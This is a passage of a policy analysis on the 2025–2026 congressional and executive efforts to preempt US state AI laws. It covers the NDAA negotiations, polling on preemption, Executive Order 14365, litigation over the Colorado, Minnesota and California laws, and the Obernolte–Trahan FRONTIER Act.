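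State attorneys general were harder for Republican leaders to dismiss. On November 25, the National Association of Attorneys General sent congressional leaders a letter signed by 36 attorneys general from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. They asked Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the defense bill (JURIST, *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, 2025) and offered to work on federal rules instead. The signers included the attorneys general of Louisiana, Scalise's home state, and Mississippi, the home state of Senate Armed Services chairman Roger Wicker.

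Eighteen states did not sign the letter, but not signing did not always mean supporting preemption. Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*, a law firm's summary, noted that Attorney General Tim Griffin of Arkansas, one of the states that did not sign, had praised the removal of an earlier ban. Other Republicans objected individually, including Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* showed that some of the plan's critics disagreed on almost everything else. Republican opposition was especially awkward for Scalise because he could not blame it on Democrats or ARI's donors.

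### What the polls asked

ARI's releases on the faith and whistleblower letters cited a poll by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group, and the polling firm YouGov. The two organizations asked voters about Congress "adding a provision to a military spending bill" to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence." Fifty-seven percent opposed the idea, 19 percent favored it and 24 percent were unsure, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*.

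That supports ARI's claim of a 3-to-1 margin, but MacKenzie also repeated the institute's claim of "majorities across parties," which the institute's own figures contradict. Among Trump voters, 43 percent were opposed, 25 percent were in favor and 32 percent were unsure. The Institute for Family Studies released the results on November 21 in *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025), which gave no sample size or interview dates and offered the methodology only on request. In *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, Michael Toscano and Bailey had given a date of June 18 and a sample of 763 for the institute's June poll. Toscano, who spoke for the institute about the November poll, also signed the faith leaders' letter.

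The technology industry's own poll appeared to have the opposite result. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted for the trade group, found 71 percent in favor of a single national AI policy. The figure rose to 75 percent after a series of questions about China, startups and the 1,000 state bills, and TechNet put the higher figure in its headline. Demand Progress also commissioned a poll, *National AI Toplines* (2025), which included questions on both the defense bill and a national standard.

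| Poll | Sample and dates | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | Sample size and dates not published | Support or oppose using a military spending bill to block state AI regulation | 19% support, 57% oppose |
| TechNet | 1,978 registered voters, November 22–24 | One national AI policy or 50 state policies | 71% national, 29% state |
| Demand Progress | 1,842 likely voters, November 24–25 | Keep the provision out of the NDAA, or don't block a policy that could increase innovation | 48% keep it out, 30% don't block it |
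| Demand Progress | 1,529 likely voters, November 24–25 | One national standard, or a federal minimum that states can exceed | 34% one standard, 53% minimum |

These results do not really conflict, because a voter can want one national policy and still object to Congress blocking state laws before it has written one. TechNet did not ask about the defense bill or a moratorium, and its main question had no "don't know" option. TechNet also misreported one answer in its summary, writing that 68 percent agreed that state and local authorities should not set AI "security standards." The question was about "national security standards," which few people would expect a state to set.

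Demand Progress tilted its questions the other way by presenting the provision as a Republican policy that Democrats opposed. That probably helps explain why Republicans in its poll supported the provision, 44 percent to 32, while Trump voters in the Institute for Family Studies poll opposed it. Demand Progress's question about a federal minimum is more useful because it mentioned neither party and offered the option of having both federal and state rules, which most voters chose. Republicans still preferred a single standard, 46 percent to 38, so Scalise's idea had more support in his own party than the 3-to-1 figure suggests.

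## What the final law said and what followed

On December 2, 2025, Steve Scalise gave up on adding preemption to the defense bill. He told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it and that Republican leaders were "still looking at other places," Bloomberg reported. ARI declared victory the next day. MLex's *US AI policy group celebrates state AI law preemption dropping from NDAA* (2025) reported the statement while negotiators were still finishing the bill's text.

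In MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, Brad Carson credited "a widespread and powerful coalition" of parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders, workers and voters. He said the industry had "activated a movement that clapped back" and that Congress had "gotten the message." Carson was right to credit a movement rather than ARI alone, since some of the largest efforts had no documented link to the group. But he was too hopeful about Congress, where Scalise had just said he would look for another bill to carry preemption. Nine days later, President Trump bypassed Congress with an executive order.

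### The law that Congress passed

The compromise text, dated December 8, reached the floor as a House amendment to a Senate bill, S. 1071. The House passed it 312–112 on December 10, and the Senate agreed to it unchanged, 77–20, on December 17. Trump signed it the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. It is Public Law 119-60 in the government's GovInfo database.

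The law contains no general preemption of state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) found that the main attempts at preemption in the following year all came from the executive branch and that none was a statute.

The law's main AI provisions cover how the Pentagon tests, buys and protects AI. Section 1533 requires the defense secretary to set up a team to oversee AI models across the department. The team must write a common framework for assessing them, with performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and a check against the Pentagon's ethical principles. Section 1534 creates a task force to build AI sandboxes, isolated computing environments where the military can train and try out systems, according to Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026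 National Defense Authorization Act*. Under section 6601, a center at the National Security Agency must write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states.

The most unusual provision, Section 1535, sets up a committee of senior defense officials to plan for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence," as quoted by DefenseScoop (2025). The committee must also study technologies that might lead to such systems and assess adversaries' progress. The law does not define artificial general intelligence. Lawfare, which covers national security law, wrote that people commonly take it to mean AI that could automate most jobs requiring human thought. LawAI, a legal research institute, also highlighted new security requirements for AI that the Pentagon buys and a provision on waivers of its autonomous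 weapons policy.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had lobbied for some of these provisions. In a list of five "wins" in the law, it wrote that it had "helped ensure" that section 1533 survived the final negotiations, and it welcomed section 1535 as preparation for future risks. The claim about section 1533 is ARI's own, and the group was trying to influence the same private talks that it had criticized over preemption. However, section 1533 was already in at least one chamber's version of the bill, while preemption was in neither.

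ARI had supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate's version of the defense bill included the measure, but the final law did not.

### Why the provision failed

Mike Rogers, the House Armed Services chairman, opposed preemption and had the most direct power to keep it out of the bill. The "four corners" custom also gave senior Democrats on the relevant committees a say long before any floor vote. According to Hakeem Jeffries, the dispute had still not reached the party leaders on December 1. The proposal seems to have stalled in the ordinary negotiations, before anyone had to count votes for it.

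Getting enough votes would have been a problem anyway. The Congressional Progressive Caucus had voted by a super-majority to oppose attaching any preemption or moratorium to the bill. In the Senate, Republicans held 53 seats, so at least 24 of the 77 senators who passed the final version were Democrats or independents allied with them. If 18 of the 77 had turned against the bill over preemption, it would have fallen short of the 60 votes needed to end debate. Fewer might have done so, because voting against a defense bill is uncomfortable, but Republican leaders would have risked the whole bill by including preemption.

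Republicans were too divided for Scalise to dare Democrats to vote the bill down. Besides Rogers, Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators were objecting in public, and Trump's endorsement did not win them over.

The lack of an agreed text made all of this worse, because members who might have accepted a federal standard had none to read. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* mostly blamed this part of the strategy. It argued that Scalise and Ted Cruz had twice pushed for preemption without a meaningful federal standard, which united child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders against them. This explains well why the opposition was so broad, but it is less convincing as a full account of the defeat, because drafts with some federal rules were circulating by November 20 and the plan still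 failed.

The effect of outside pressure is harder to measure, but the dates offer some evidence. The whistleblowers' letter went out on December 2, the day Scalise gave way, so it is very unlikely to have changed his mind. Brian Schatz had promised to block the measure on November 17, two days before Demand Progress sent its coalition letter and a week before the letters ARI publicized. Those letters did not create the Democratic opposition, though they may have strengthened it.

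The letters probably mattered more to Republicans, who had to choose between Trump and critics at home. The state lawmakers' letter of November 24 had 103 Republican signers, and the attorneys general of Scalise's and Roger Wicker's home states signed another the next day. Both letters arrived in time to make the plan look politically risky. ARI publicized the first letter but has no documented role in the second. Scalise said only that the defense bill was the wrong place for the plan.

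The committee leaders' resistance and the need for Democratic votes are the best-supported explanations. Outside groups made both obstacles harder for Republican leaders to overcome.

### The executive order

On December 11, the day after the House passed the defense bill, Trump signed the order he had held back in November. Executive Order 14365 kept the leaked draft's two main threats: a Justice Department task force whose sole job was to fight state AI laws in court, and the loss of leftover broadband money for states whose laws the administration judged "onerous." California was especially exposed because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

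MacKenzie reported in *President Signs Preemption Executive Order* that Carson predicted the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts." Carson called its legal theory a "flimsy and overly broad" reading of the Constitution's Commerce Clause, "cooked up by venture capitalists." The clause gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have long held that it also stops states from discriminating against that trade or burdening it too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. The task force could ask judges to strike down state AI laws on that ground.

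Carson had reason to doubt that this would work. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bars the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. It rejected the argument that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. A state AI law that treats local and outside companies alike has a fair chance of being upheld under that decision, though a judge could still find a particular one too burdensome.

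ARI's release described the threat to broadband funding more broadly than the order did. MacKenzie wrote that the Commerce Department would cut funding for states that had "passed AI safeguards," but the order covered only laws the administration considered onerous, and only leftover broadband money.

### What the courts and agencies did

The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI each sued over Colorado's AI Act, the 2024 law on discrimination by high-risk systems. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled. The new law relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements," Broadband Breakfast reported.

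Colorado is the best evidence that the order could work without a victory in court. A state that faces a federal lawsuit may weaken its law, which gives the administration much of what it wanted. But the order may not have been decisive. Polis had supported a federal moratorium, and Colorado lawmakers had already postponed their law in 2025, before Trump signed the order.

The Federal Trade Commission took longer, voting 2–0 on July 1 to seek comment on a policy statement about AI accuracy. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." Implied preemption means that a federal rule can override a conflicting state one even if Congress never said so. Colorado's law was an odd example because, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, the state had already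 repealed the provisions at issue. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. Even if adopted, the statement would have limited legal force. An agency's valid regulations can override state law, but a policy statement mostly explains how the agency reads existing law, and courts do not have to agree.

In August the Justice Department backed another xAI lawsuit, which challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools that use AI to make fake nude images of real people. A federal judge was then considering whether to suspend the ban, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). Carson had warned that the order threatened safeguards with wide public support, and the Minnesota case supports that warning better than the Colorado case does.

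xAI has also challenged a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. Haykel had expected the 2025 moratorium to block that law. A district court refused to suspend it, and by July the case was before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. That was a setback for xAI, but it says little about Carson's prediction. The company brought the suit itself, and California's main defense, that the law serves "an important governmental interest," is the kind of argument lawyers make in free speech cases.

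By November 29, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a law. Carson's prediction that the administration would be blocked had not come true, but the administration had not clearly won either.

The order did not stop states from passing new laws either. Connecticut enacted a broad AI law in 2026. CCIA, the technology trade group, had opposed the bill in committee and then asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment." Lamont had also complained about separate state rules, but he signed the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Illinois legislators passed a bill on frontier model safety the same spring.

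### ARI's campaign in Massachusetts

The White House sent Congress a legislative framework on March 20, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In the more serious attempt at a law, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were working on a bill that would pair preemption with federal rules.

ARI pressed Trahan in her own district while the bill was still being prepared. In May it launched a petition with Public Citizen, Demand Progress, Encode, Design It for Us and local chapters of the progressive group Indivisible. It then ran advertisements asking voters to call Trahan's office, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*. More than forty civil society groups also wrote to Trahan, as did Massachusetts state lawmakers. Demand Progress had run its own coalition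 in November 2025, but now it and ARI, two of the main opponents of preemption, were openly working together.

The petition had just over 4,000 signatures when the ads began, a small number for a state of about seven million people. Trahan was still a sensible target because Republicans needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and a Democratic co-author could make preemption more acceptable to other Democrats. Carson said that Trump and the technology industry "would love to see a Democrat" take up their plan to freeze state AI laws.

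### From a three-year ban to a federal minimum

Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4. It would have restricted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratoriums, it included substantial federal rules. Developers of frontier models would have had to disclose safety information and report serious incidents, and the draft provided for independent organizations to verify their work. It would also have protected employees who report problems, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

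The sponsors' case appeared in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They argued that AI would be governed one way or another, and that the question was whether Congress would build a clear national framework. Two Republicans and two Democrats joined them in supporting the draft. But House Democrats' commission on AI rejected it the same day, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive talks (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026)).

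On July 23 the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. The bill would bar states from placing new substantive duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, regulate businesses and people who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

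Unlike a bare moratorium, the bill would also let the federal government order a developer to hold back a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation. The developer could demand a fast hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, according to a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

ARI did not reject the bill. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson said that the sponsors had addressed some critical concerns. ARI still had five objections, and Carson made all of them himself except the one about whistleblowers:

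- State laws would give way immediately, although the private auditors meant to check companies' safety work would take years to establish.
- The three-year limit had gone, so preemption would be permanent.
- Loose drafting might extend it from catastrophic risk to state laws that protect patients and consumers.
- Whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations of the new rules.
- Developers would decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a dangerous model outweighed the risks.

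The first objection, that states would lose their rules before federal ones were working, is the strongest. ARI and its allies had made the same complaint in 2025, and Congress could address it by delaying preemption until the auditors were ready. Carson overstated the second objection when he said the bill would permanently tie "the hands of states on AI laws," because states would keep most of their powers over AI and a later Congress could change the law. The bill was also much narrower than the "ban on state AI legislation" that ARI's Massachusetts ads had warned about.

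Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

On November 19, after Democrats had won the House for the next Congress, Trahan published a summary of a rewritten version. It replaced the bar on state duties with "floor preemption," under which federal rules would set a minimum and override only state laws that protected people less. That would address much of ARI's case against the July bill. ARI had been pressing Trahan since May, but the election had also strengthened the Democrats' bargaining position, so the ads alone do not explain the change.

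A floor would remove much of the point of preemption for the industry, because a company selling the same model everywhere would still have to satisfy the strictest state. It would also lead to arguments over which law is "more protective" when a state's rule is tougher in one respect and weaker in another. Trahan issued the summary herself, and Obernolte and the other Republican sponsors may not accept the change. She had not released the full text by November 29. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

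### The next defense bill

The House passed its NDAA for fiscal year 2027 in July by 216–212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By mid-October the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). No public reports had linked AI preemption to either version by early December 2026. That is only mildly reassuring for opponents of preemption, because neither version of the previous year's bill contained it when Scalise raised the idea in mid-November. But any compromise would again need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats who expect to control the House in January have little reason to give Republicans a broad ban on state AI laws in December.
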